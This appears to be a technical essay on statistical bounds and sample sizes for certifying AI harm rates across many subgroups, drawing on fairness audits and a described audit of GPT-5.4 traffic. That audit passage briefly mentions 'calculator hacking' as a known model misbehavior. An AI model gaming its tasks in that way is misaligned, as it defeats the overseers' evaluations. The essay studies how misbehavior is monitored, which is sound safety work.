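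An auditor who lists the fine groups may as well list broader ones too, because adding them loosens the bounds very little. If each of the four attributes can also take the value "any", the list grows from 10,000 groups to 14,641, and the bound for the smallest groups rises from 70% to 72%.

Theoretical guarantees for trained models also depend on the logarithm of the number of groups and the size of each group. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) use a union bound over n groups that contains the term ln(2n√m/δ)/m for a group of m examples. They note that the bound becomes vacuous when every group holds a single example.

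It is also hard to show that a small group is worse off than average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the smallest disparity that can reach statistical significance at each group size. In a group of only a few cases, even the largest possible disparity may not be significant. Significance is easier to reach when the harm is rare, at least before correcting for the number of groups tested. If the overall rate is 0.2%, a group of ten will contain at least one harmful case only 2% of the time by chance, so one case is enough for significance at the 5% level. After correction for 10,000 groups, three harmful cases are needed, an observed rate of 30%.

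### OpenAI's detectable rate

Williams and colleagues used a union bound in 2026 to decide what an audit of GPT-5.4's traffic could rule out. The audit looked for new kinds of misbehavior, ones missing from their list of known categories. Before looking at the production data, they preregistered a prediction that no new kind would occur at or above a "detectable" rate, which they calculated from four numbers:

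- The sample has about 700,000 items.
- The audit finds any new kind that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
- At most 10 new kinds exist.
- The total probability of error is 5%.

The union bound gives each possible kind an error probability of 5%/10, or 0.5%. The detectable rate θ is then the rate at which a kind would turn up fewer than ten times in the sample with probability 0.5%:

Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = 0.005, with N = 700,000 and the sum running from k = 0 to 9

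At so low a rate, the count is very nearly Poisson, and a Poisson count with mean 20.0 has a 0.5% chance of staying below ten. So θ is 20.0/700,000 = 0.00286%, or one item in 35,000. The audit found no new kind, as predicted.

That threshold is high mostly because discovery requires ten occurrences. If one were enough, the required mean would be 5.3 and the detectable rate 0.00076%. Allowing for ten kinds matters much less, since the detectable rate would be 0.0022% with one possible kind and 0.0034% with 100.

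For a group with a 1% share of the traffic, the sample contains 7,000 items. The required mean is still about 20, so the detectable rate is 20/7,000, or 0.29%. That is one item in 350, a hundred times the rate detectable across all traffic. Auditing all 700,000 items would not lower this rate, because a kind of misbehavior that occurs at a rate of 0.29% in this group and nowhere else makes up only 0.00286% of all traffic. A developer who wanted the guarantee to hold for 100 such groups together, with up to ten new kinds in each, would be making 1,000 statements, which would raise the required mean to 27.2 and the detectable rate to 0.39%.

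The calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind that occurs ten times or more. If the audit missed 1% of such kinds, the error probability for each kind at the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the total for ten kinds from 5% to 15%. Williams and colleagues have only limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, from a retrospective test in which it would have caught one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking. A pattern that appears ten times among 700,000 items, and only in one small group, seems much harder to notice.

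### Groups chosen after seeing the data

The K in the union bound is the number of groups the developer could have reported. A developer who looks through 1,000 groups and writes about the three most striking has to correct for all 1,000. If there is no limit on how the developer may define a group, no correction is large enough, because the developer could define a group as exactly the harmful messages in the sample and report a rate of 100%.

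One remedy is to split the sample, using one half to choose the groups and the other half to bound their rates. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) suggests fitting a regression tree to the first half and treating each leaf as a group. The bounds then need correction only for the chosen groups, but each bound uses only half of its group's cases. For a group with no harmful cases, halving the sample roughly doubles a 95% bound. Correcting for 20 groups has about the same effect, because ln(20/0.05) is exactly twice ln(1/0.05). Splitting is therefore worthwhile only when the search covers many more than 20 groups.

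Uniform-convergence bounds allow the analyst to search the whole sample, provided the groups come from a family of limited complexity. For example, there are infinitely many possible age ranges, but a sample contains finitely many ages, so many ranges pick out the same cases. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases from which the family can pick out every subset. For age ranges it is 2, because a range can contain both, either or neither of two different ages, but it cannot contain the youngest and oldest of three without the middle one. A family of VC dimension d picks out at most roughly nᵈ different subsets of n cases, so d ln n replaces ln K. The proofs compare the sample with a second, imaginary one, so that only the cases in the two samples matter.

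*An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) proves a bound of this type for rates within groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, every group in the family has an observed rate within

√(1000(d ln(8n) + ln(4/δ))/n_g)

of its true rate, where n is the size of the whole sample and n_g the number of cases from the group. The error depends on the group's own count, as it should, but the constant is enormous. For age ranges in a sample of 100,000, the formula gives less than 100 percentage points only when the group has more than about 31,600 cases.

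The paper also shows why the total sample size has to appear in the formula. If n cases are scattered at random over n groups, and each case is harmful with probability 1/2, then some group will contain at least about ln n/ln ln n cases, all with the same label, with a probability that does not shrink to zero as n grows. That group's observed rate could be 100% when its true rate is 50%. Under a single-group bound, such a result would be nearly impossible, which is correct for a group chosen in advance.

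*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives a version that suits rare harm better. The error is at most 7√(Dp̂/n_g) + 16D/n_g, where D is the complexity term and p̂ is the observed rate. When a group has no observed harmful cases, only the second term remains, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, as the rule of three bound does.

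In practice, using a finite list of groups is usually better than either theorem. If ages are whole years from 13 to 100, there are only 3,916 possible ranges. The union bound over all of them gives an upper bound of 3.7% for any range with 300 cases and no harmful ones, however the analyst chose it. In one example, Cherian and Candès similarly restrict the endpoints to a grid, which leaves 1,275 intervals.

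### What multicalibration guarantees leave out

Multicalibration is the guarantee over many groups that theorists have studied most closely. Suppose a model predicts, for each message, the probability of a harmful response. The model is calibrated if 10% of the messages it gives a 10% probability get harmful responses, and likewise for its other predictions. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group on a list. Small groups are a problem here too, and researchers deal with them in two ways.

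One is to leave them out. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, consider only groups whose share is at least γ, and within those groups only ranges of predictions that cover at least a fraction ψ of the members. For a finite set of candidate models, the number of cases that brings every measured calibration error within ε of its true value is of order

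log(number of groups × number of models/(δλ)) / (ε²γψ)

where λ is the width of the prediction ranges. Roughly 1/ε² cases have to land in each range of each group, and as little as a fraction γψ of the sample does so. Shabat and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on ε, γ and ψ. An earlier result, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018, had needed a number proportional to 1/(ε³(γψ)^(3/2)). For γ = 1%, ψ = 10% and an error of five percentage points, 1/(ε²γψ) is 400,000, before the logarithm and the constant. A group with a share below γ gets no guarantee at all, and the model could be badly wrong about every one of its members.

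The other way is to multiply each group's error by its share. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) takes this approach and finds that about 1/ε³ cases are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². The required sample size again depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, and the guarantee nominally covers every group, however small.

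The guarantee gives a small group little protection. The error within a group is the weighted error divided by the group's share, and *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) does the same division for its own guarantees. If the weighted error is at most one percentage point, the error can be ten points within a group with a 10% share and 100 points within a group with a 1% share. Limiting the error in the 1% group to one point would require a weighted error of 0.01 points, which would raise 1/ε³ from a million to a trillion. Applying the same guarantee to a sample from that group alone would take about a million cases.

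Fairness auditing uses the same weighting. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) defines the size of a violation as the group's share times its disparity. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) calls the weighting "a concession" to the difficulty of estimating anything for small groups. Applied to harm rates with a limit of 0.1 percentage points, this rule would let a group with a 1% share have a rate ten percentage points above average. A group with a 0.1% share could receive a harmful response to every message and still pass. The weighting makes sense for counting total harm, but it guarantees almost nothing to the members of a group. A minimum share at least makes clear which groups have no protection.

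### Other ways to spend the error

The union bound requires only that the groups' error probabilities add up to δ, so they need not be equal. With 100 groups and δ = 5%, a developer who is most worried about teenagers could assign them an error probability of 2.5% and divide the other 2.5% equally among the remaining 99 groups. After 300 clean cases in each group, the teenagers' upper bound would be 1.2% instead of 2.5%, while the other groups' bounds would rise only from 2.5% to 2.7%. The developer has to fix the division before seeing the results. Even assigning the whole 5% to teenagers would lower their bound only to 0.99%.

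Holm's procedure can certify that groups' harm rates are below a limit, such as 1%. For each group, the developer computes a p-value, the probability of a count as low as the one observed if the true rate were exactly at the limit. The smallest p-value must be at most δ/K, the next smallest at most δ/(K − 1), and so on, and the developer stops certifying groups at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The probability of any false certificate is still at most δ. Suppose that M groups have true rates at or above the limit. Just before the first false certificate is issued, none of these groups has been certified, so at least M groups remain and the threshold is at most δ/M. By the union bound, the probability that any of those M groups has a p-value of δ/M or less is at most δ.

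Holm's procedure can help a small group a great deal if the others are easy to certify. Suppose nine groups have 1,000 clean cases each and a tenth has 300. The tenth has a p-value of 0.049 for a limit of 1%, so it fails the equal-share threshold of 0.005. Under Holm's procedure, the nine large groups pass first, which raises the threshold for the tenth to 0.05, so it passes too. If all ten groups had 300 clean cases, none would pass. The procedure gives the developer only a yes or no for each group, not a numerical bound.

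A weaker guarantee may be enough for finding harmful groups than for certifying safe ones. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of flagged groups that were flagged wrongly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it at a level q by sorting the p-values, finding the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iq/K, and flagging the groups with the i smallest p-values. Suppose a group has four harmful cases in 300 when the overall rate is 0.2%. The probability of a count at least that high by chance is 0.33%. With 100 groups, this group would not be flagged at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05%. Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10% would flag it if at least three other groups had smaller p-values.

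Cherian and Candès use this procedure to flag groups because they consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate. They tested it on data from 6,781 people assessed by COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They audited 58 subpopulations by race, gender and age (elsewhere the paper gives 48) for false positive rates more than five points above average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. The audit flagged younger African-American defendants and nearly every group under 25. But the guarantee is for large samples, and its proof assumes that no group's share is close to zero. It is also an average over all the flags, so it does not give the probability that a particular small group's flag is false. A group without a flag may have had too few cases to be flagged.

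For certification, Cherian and Candès compute simultaneous bounds with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement.
2. For each group, compute how far its estimate has moved from the original one, multiplied by a factor that depends on the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these values over all groups.
4. Repeat several hundred times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values to set every group's margin.

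If two groups overlap heavily, their estimates are strongly correlated and including both barely raises the maximum, so the method gives tighter bounds than the union bound. Its coverage approaches exactly 95% as the sample grows.

In the basic version, the factor in step 2 makes the margin inversely proportional to the square of the group's share. A group with a 1% share has a margin 10,000 times that of the whole population, although its smaller sample justifies a margin only about ten times as wide. Cherian and Candès call the resulting bounds practically unusable for small groups. They rescale the factor so that margins follow the usual square-root rule, but only for groups above a chosen share, which is 1% in their experiments. Below that share, the margin again grows with the inverse square, so a group with a 0.1% share has a margin 100 times that of a 1% group.

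The large-sample guarantee can also fall short. In one simulation with 200 cases, nominal 90% bounds all held at once only 81% of the time. When harms are rare, the sample may contain none, and the bootstrap then gives every group a margin of zero, the same weakness it has with a single group. Exact binomial bounds with δ/K are safer for rare harms, though they are wider than necessary when groups overlap.

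### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend lenient corrections for multiple comparisons in experiments on whether AI models make people more capable of causing harm. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and that strict corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". They also recommend reporting both the corrected and the raw p-values.

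The argument is convincing for flags. The group with four harmful cases in 300 has an observed rate nearly seven times the overall rate, and it would be odd to ignore it because the developer had also looked at 99 other groups. The argument does not apply to upper bounds. Correction makes a flag harder to raise, but it also makes an upper bound higher and a certificate of safety harder to earn. A developer who left out the correction for upper bounds would make more false claims of safety, the error Vaccaro and colleagues most want to avoid. They ask for a similar asymmetry, in which a result that is not significant does not count as evidence of safety unless a further test shows that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

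Groups flagged by a lenient test need a second check, because uncorrected 5% tests could flag as many as 50 of 1,000 groups by chance even when all of them are at the overall rate. If the developer then draws fresh cases from 50 flagged groups, the new bounds need correction for 50 groups instead of 1,000, which lowers ln(K/δ) from 9.9 to 6.9.

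## Why the bounds say little about a few hundred cases

Adding groups widens the bounds slowly, but with 300 cases the bound for even a single group can be wider than the harm rate being estimated. Tests of this size are common. For example, FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and Bowyer and colleagues point out that some categories have fewer than three problems.

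Suppose every group has 300 cases and a true harm rate of 1%, so we expect three harmful cases in each. The first two rows of the table give the half-width of a two-sided 95% interval at that rate, in percentage points. The last two rows give the 95% upper bound on the harm rate for a group in which the grader finds no harmful cases. With 100 or 1,000 groups, the bounds hold for all groups at once.

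| Bound, with 300 cases per group | 1 group | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, half-width | ±7.8 | ±11.8 | ±13.3 |
| Bernstein form of Bennett, half-width | ±2.0 | ±3.3 | ±3.8 |
| Empirical Bernstein, upper bound after no harm | 2.9% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Exact binomial, upper bound after no harm | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

A bound is uninformative if its half-width is larger than the rate, or if its upper limit is above the threshold the developer wants to rule out. All six bounds in the table are uninformative about a rate of 1%, even though the Bernstein row assumes that the developer knows the variance. Solving Bennett's inequality numerically, without Bernstein's simplification, lowers the entries in that row only to 1.9, 3.1 and 3.7 percentage points. With 300 cases, the Bernstein half-width is larger than the true rate until that rate reaches about 3.2% for one group,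 6.9% for 100 groups and 8.7% for 1,000.

Whether the upper bounds are informative depends on the threshold. The exact bound is below a 5% threshold in all three columns, but the empirical Bernstein bound is below it only for a single group. With a 1% threshold, only the exact bound for a single group is below it, at 0.99%.

The width has three causes: slack in the inequalities, the correction for many groups, and the small number of harmful cases. An exact method removes the slack and lowers the bound from the 8.3% in the table to 3.2%. Bounding one group instead of 1,000 then lowers it to 1.0%. No analysis of the group's own data can lower it further without breaking the 95% guarantee.

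### Slack in the inequalities

If three of the 300 cases are harmful, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 8.8% and the exact interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. Most, but not all, of the difference comes from Hoeffding's use of the worst-case variance. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) cites a recent result that the exact interval needs the most samples when half the outcomes are positive. With 150 harmful cases in 300, the worst-case variance is correct, but Hoeffding's interval of ±7.8 points is still wider than the exact interval of ±5.8.

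Hoeffding's inequality becomes looser as harm gets rarer. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes tests for how often a system gives ridiculous answers, calculates how many samples are needed to show that the rate is below 0.052%. Hoeffding's inequality requires about ten million, while a test based on the Chernoff bound requires fewer than 10,000. The required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the rate under Hoeffding's inequality, and roughly with the inverse of the rate under the Chernoff bound.

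Sometimes a developer can change the question so that an exact method applies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) turns continuous scores into yes-or-no outcomes by checking each against a threshold. In one comparison, with normally distributed scores, the exact bound had a smaller error with 100 samples than Bernstein's bound had with 250. Similarly, a developer who grades severity could bound the share of responses graded above 0.5 instead of the average severity, if the decision depends on that share.

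After that, the bounds can be tightened very little. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) describes Blaker's interval, which also guarantees its coverage and is often shorter than the Clopper–Pearson interval, though it can consist of several separate pieces. It is two-sided and cannot improve on the one-sided exact bound for a sample with no harmful cases.

### When the small Bernstein term matters

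The Bernstein half-width is √(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n), where L is ln(2K/δ) for K groups. The second term is easy to ignore in a large sample. Dividing it by the first gives

√(L/(18nσ²))

For rare harm, nσ² is close to the expected number of harmful cases. With 10,000 cases at a rate of 1%, that number is about 100, and the second term is 4.5% of the first. With 300 cases at the same rate, it is about three, and the second term is 26% of the first for one group and 45% for 1,000 groups.

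The term is even larger relative to the rate itself. It equals 0.41 percentage points for one group, 0.92 for 100 and 1.18 for 1,000, so with 1,000 groups it alone exceeds the 1% rate. L/(3n) is larger than p whenever the expected number of harmful cases, np, is below L/3, which is 1.2 cases for one group and 3.5 for 1,000.

A sharper proof could shrink this term, but each additional harmful case would still raise the observed rate by 0.33 percentage points, a third of the true rate.

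### The price of covering many groups

For a group with no harmful cases, covering 100 groups instead of one multiplies the exact bound by 2.5, and covering 1,000 multiplies it by 3.3. These factors are smaller when the sample contains some harmful cases. With three harmful cases in 300, the upper bound is 2.6% for one group, 4.6% for 100 and 5.5% for 1,000, so the factors are 1.8 and 2.1.

The union bound is nearly exact for independent groups, so a better inequality cannot reduce the correction for checking many groups at once by much. If 100 independent groups each have a true harm rate of 1%, and 300 cases are sampled from each, the probability that at least one group shows no harmful cases is 99.3%.

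Making fewer statements does reduce the correction for multiple testing. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for checking medical imaging models, warn that testing every pair of subgroups requires so large a correction that the tests will often miss real differences. The toolbox instead compares each group with a single complementary group. For 100 groups, this reduces the number of tests from 4,950 to 100 and ln(K/δ) from 11.5 to 7.6.

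### Too few harmful cases

A sample of 300 cases contains no harmful ones 4.9% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and 74% of the time if it is 0.1%. A perfectly safe system always produces such a sample, so a test that never raises a false alarm about such a system can't flag a sample with no harmful cases. Whatever method it uses, the test can therefore detect a rate of 0.1% at most 26% of the time.

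The same arithmetic applies to much larger samples. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models answer about 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One harmful response in that sample is a rate of 0.001%, and a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But a group that makes up 0.3% of the sample has only 300 conversations, so the true rate must be 1% to give the same chance. Williams and colleagues give a similar warning about catastrophic failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

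Finding a few harmful cases does not solve the problem, because nearby rates can produce the same counts. Suppose a developer knows that the true rate is either 1% or 2%, considers the two equally likely, and has to guess which from 300 cases. Only the number of harmful cases matters, because their order carries no information about the rate. The best rule is to choose the rate under which the observed count is more probable, which here means guessing 2% if there are five or more harmful cases and 1% otherwise. The table gives the best rule's error probabilities for this and other pairs of rates.

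| Possible rates | Guess the higher rate at | Wrong if the lower is true | Wrong if the higher is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 0.2% | 1 or more | 26% | 55% | 40% |
| 1% or 2% | 5 or more | 18% | 28% | 23% |
| 5% or 10% | 22 or more | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% or 5% | 8 or more | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

With only 300 cases, a developer cannot reliably tell whether an update doubled a group's harm rate from 1% to 2%, whatever decision rule they use, even if they know that those are the only two possible rates. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, the best rule is only slightly better than a coin toss.

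A general inequality explains why the first three rows differ so much although the higher rate is always twice the lower. *Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback* (2023) states that any rule for telling two distributions apart from n samples has an average error of at least

¼(1 − d²)²ⁿ

Here d is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how different the distributions are. For harm rates p and q, d² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)). For 1% and 2%, the inequality gives a minimum error of 15%, somewhat below the 23% that the best rule achieves. When both rates are small, the expression is close to

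¼e^(−(√(np) − √(nq))²)

When the harm rates p and q are small, the bounds for n cases depend almost entirely on np and nq, the expected numbers of harmful cases at each rate. With 300 cases, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate means distinguishing an expected count of 3 from an expected count of 6, and the hundreds of harmless cases hardly help.

### The WinoBias calculation

An early calculation for language models made small datasets look even weaker than they are. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considered a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is five percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that don't. The paper used Bernstein's inequality to calculate that showing with 95% confidence that such a gap is real would take 11,903 sentences. That is 3.8 times the 3,160 sentences in WinoBias, then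 the largest dataset for the purpose. By the same calculation, WinoBias could establish only gaps of at least 9.75 points.

To get that number, the paper gives each sentence a score whose average is the gap. When half the sentences fit the stereotype, a correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores +2 or −2, depending on the kind of sentence. The required number of sentences for an observed gap t is

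n > (2σ² + 4t/3) ln(2/δ)/t²

With t = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and σ² = 4, this gives 11,903.

The variance of 4 is a worst case, which would require a system that got essentially every sentence wrong. The squared score is 4 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is four times the error rate, and the variance is that average minus t². At an error rate of 30%, the variance is about 1.2 and the formula gives a required sample of about 3,600 sentences. At error rates below about 26%, WinoBias is large enough.

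Ethayarajh chose Bernstein's inequality because it accounts for the variance, and found it better than Hoeffding's in experiments. With the worst-case variance, both Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities lose their advantage over Hoeffding's. For the same scores, Hoeffding's inequality requires 11,804 sentences, slightly fewer than Bernstein's.

The scoring method adds some noise because it allows for random variation in the number of sentences of each kind. If the dataset is split evenly by design, a direct comparison of the two halves has a variance of about 0.84 at a 30% error rate. The required sample size then falls to about 2,600 sentences, which is fewer than WinoBias has.

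The paper's broader warning still applies to a few hundred cases. With 300 sentences and a 30% error rate, the formula can establish a gap only if it is at least about 18 points. In a separate experiment, Ethayarajh measured how often human annotators disagreed with the accepted label in different genres of text. With 500 examples, half of them government documents, the 95% interval for how much more annotators disagreed on those documents than on other genres ran from about 0 to 12 points, while the true figure was 2.9 points.

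### What fairness audits find in small groups

A group can be too small for an audit to find unfair treatment in it. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test whether a group receives unfavourable decisions more often than everyone else. They use a normal approximation when all the counts are at least 30 and a Bayesian method otherwise. For each group size, they calculate the smallest share of unfavourable decisions that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. If 30% of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable decisions to reach significance. If half are unfavourable, it needs nine. If 90% are, a group smaller than 35 can never show significant disadvantage, even if every member is refused.

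The figure of 35 follows from the same arithmetic as a clean safety test, because 0.9³⁵ is 2.5%, the error probability on one side of a two-sided 5% test. When harm is rare, the corresponding difficulty is showing that a group is safer than average. Even with no harm in 300 cases, a two-sided exact test cannot show that a group's rate is below the overall rate unless the overall rate is above 1.2%.

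Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap larger than ten percentage points. They randomly split two standard datasets, one on criminal defendants and one on incomes, into training and test data 20 times. For one small group of defendants, the fixed threshold flagged unfairness in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. For a large group in the income data, the threshold missed a statistically significant gap.

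A finding of "no significant violation" in a small group often means only that the interval was too wide to show one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) illustrate this in *KAISEN* with simulated patients, for whom they knew the true disparities. Their 78 subgroups had a median of 308 patients, and 54 had fewer than 500. The observed gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points, yet it was not significant for any of 16 diseases. They estimate that the audit could reliably detect only an age gap of 33 points or more, and conclude that it "cannot distinguish absence of disparity from absence of resolution".

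Their detection limits are approximate, since the audit found that a ten-point gap by disability was significant for all 16 diseases, even though the estimated limit was 17 points. The limits are so high partly because a missed-diagnosis rate uses only the patients who have the disease, and the smallest age group had only about 30 of them. A developer who measures how often a chatbot fails to respond well to teenagers in crisis would have the same problem. If only 30 of 300 messages from teenagers involve a crisis, the sample size for that rate is 30.

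Some fairness scores hide this uncertainty. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the limit as the point where statistical uncertainty exceeds the measured disparity, which is close to the definition of "uninformative" above. It proposes scoring each group by the distance between zero and the nearer end of the disparity's interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. This avoids penalizing a model for noise, but a small group with a large disparity also scores zero if its interval is wide enough to include zero, just like a group the model treats fairly. Averaging the scores over many tiny groups therefore makes the overall result look better.

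Relaxing the standard for small groups would make audits easier to pass without making them more informative. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) calls metrics morally inadequate if they "lower the fairness bar" so that statisticians can produce an estimate. If a developer needs to know whether teenagers' harm rate is below 1%, showing that it is below 5% does not answer the question.

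### What 300 cases can show

A 5% limit is still worth testing to detect a gross failure. If 30 of a group's 300 responses are harmful, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 14%. With a correction for 100 groups, it runs from about 5% to 17%. Both intervals exclude rates near 1%, so the developer can be confident that the group has a serious problem, even without knowing whether the rate is 8% or 12%.

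Three hundred cases can also be enough to show that a group's harm rate is below 5%. If the developer tests only one group, it can certify this with up to eight harmful cases, and a system with a true rate of 1% would pass 99.6% of the time. If the bounds must hold for 100 groups at once, each group can have at most three harmful cases, and a group with a true rate of 1% would pass only 65% of the time.

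## How many cases each kind of claim needs

Three hundred cases can show that a group's harm rate is below 5%, but they are too few to measure a rate near 1%. Before collecting cases, a developer can decide what to claim about the group and solve the formulas for the sample size, which can range from fewer than a hundred cases to several million depending on the claim. The formulas all assume independent cases, and related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

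### Showing that a rate is below a threshold

The simplest plan is to grade n cases and pass the group only if none is harmful. The exact upper bound for a clean sample, 1 − (δ/K)^(1/n) with K groups, must then be no higher than the threshold L. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(K/δ)/(−ln(1 − L))

which is close to ln(K/δ)/L when L is small. With δ = 5%, the number of cases per group is:

| Threshold | 1 group | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
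|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 149 | 194 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 | 986 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 | 9,899 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 76,006 | 99,030 |

Lowering the threshold costs much more than adding groups, because a threshold ten times lower takes ten times as many cases.

These are the smallest samples that can support the claim at all, and some published tests are too small for the claims based on them. In the 2026 conference paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat "the model cannot do this" as the claim that the model's success rate is below a threshold. They report that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

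The plan fails most groups that should pass. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a group's true rate is 0.5%. All 299 cases are harmless with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, so the group fails about 78% of the time. A group whose rate is a fraction f of the threshold passes with probability of about (δ/K)^f. With 100 groups and 757 cases each, a group at half the threshold passes only 2.2% of the time. To pass a single-group test 95% of the time, a group needs a rate of about 0.017% or lower, which is nearly 60 times lower than the threshold.

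Extending a test after finding a harmful case raises the probability of a false certificate. Suppose a developer finds one harmful case among the 299 and collects more to reach the 473 required by the rule that allows one. A group with a harm rate of exactly 1% would pass the original test 5.0% of the time and pass after the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the probability of a false certificate would be 7.6%. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they account for repeated looks at the results.

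### Allowing some harmful cases

Factories have long used sampling plans that tolerate a few defects. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes a plan as a pair of numbers (n, c), where n is the number of items inspected and the batch is rejected if more than c of them are defective. A designer can set n and c by choosing two points on the curve that relates a batch's true defect rate to its probability of passing. These points limit the buyer's risk of accepting a bad batch and the seller's risk of having a good one rejected.

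For harm rates, the first point is the guarantee: a group at the threshold must pass with probability at most δ/K. The second is the probability that a group with an acceptable rate passes. For each allowed count c, the smallest valid n satisfies

Σ C(n, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ/K, with the sum running from i = 0 to c

The table gives plans for a 1% threshold and a single group.

| Harmful cases allowed | Cases needed | Passes if the true rate is 0.5% | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% |
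|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Every plan in the table gives the same protection against a false certificate, but plans with more cases give a good group a better chance of passing. If the developer expects a rate near 0.1%, 473 cases are probably enough. An 80% chance of passing takes about 1,900 cases if the expected rate is 0.5% and about 14,000 if it is 0.8%. If the threshold is 0.1% and the true rates are a tenth of those in the table, each plan needs about ten times as many cases.

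Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives an example in a 2005 guide to testing nuclear fuel. At most 1% of the fuel kernels in a batch may be misshapen, and a sample of 2,825 contains 12 that are. If the true fraction were 1%, the probability of finding 12 or fewer would be about 0.05%, so the batch passes with 99.95% confidence, above the required 95%. In a safety test, 12 harmful cases in 2,825 would meet a 1% threshold even after a correction for 100 groups, which limits the error probability for each group to 0.05%.

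Planning for 100 groups is harder than that example suggests, because the developer also wants groups with harm rates below the threshold to pass. With about 5,400 cases per group and up to 31 harmful ones allowed, a group whose harm rate is half the threshold has an 81% chance of passing. If all 100 groups have that rate, about 19 will still fail. An 80% chance that all 100 pass requires about 11,000 cases per group, or 1.1 million in total.

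How low to set the probabilities of a false certificate and a false failure depends on which error is more serious. In *The Number of Tests Needed to Detect an Increase in the Proportion*, a 1992 article on testing missiles, Telford recommends a small probability for the more serious error and a considerably larger one for the other. A safety test would normally keep the false-certificate probability low. A developer who doesn't also check the false-failure probability may spend the whole budget on a test that a good system will fail.

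### Estimating how large a rate is

A group can pass a 1% threshold without anyone knowing whether its rate is 0.5% or 0.05%. To estimate the rate within a relative margin r, the half-width of the normal interval, 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), has to be at most rp. Solving for the expected number of harmful cases gives

np = 3.84(1 − p)/r²

When harm is rare, the factor 1 − p is close to 1, so the developer needs about 15 harmful cases for a margin of ±50%, 96 for ±20% and 384 for ±10%, whatever the rate is. A lower rate means the developer has to grade more cases to find that many harmful ones.

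| Margin | Harmful cases | Cases at a rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 154,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 9,500 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 38,000 | 384,000 | 3.8 million |

Suppose the developer grades 96,000 responses and finds 96 harmful ones. The estimate is 0.100%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.081% to 0.122%, close to the planned ±20%. The normal formula is less accurate with only 15 harmful cases, where the exact interval runs from 44% below the estimate to 65% above it. Keeping the upper limit within 50% of the estimate requires at least 24 harmful cases.

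Williams and colleagues reported a self-harm figure of 3.7 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4. Estimating a rate that low over a system's whole traffic takes about 415,000 responses for a margin of ±50% and about 10 million for ±10%.

Intervals that hold for 100 groups at once need 3.2 times as many cases, because 3.48 replaces 1.96 in the formula. A margin of ±50% then requires about 48 harmful cases in each group.

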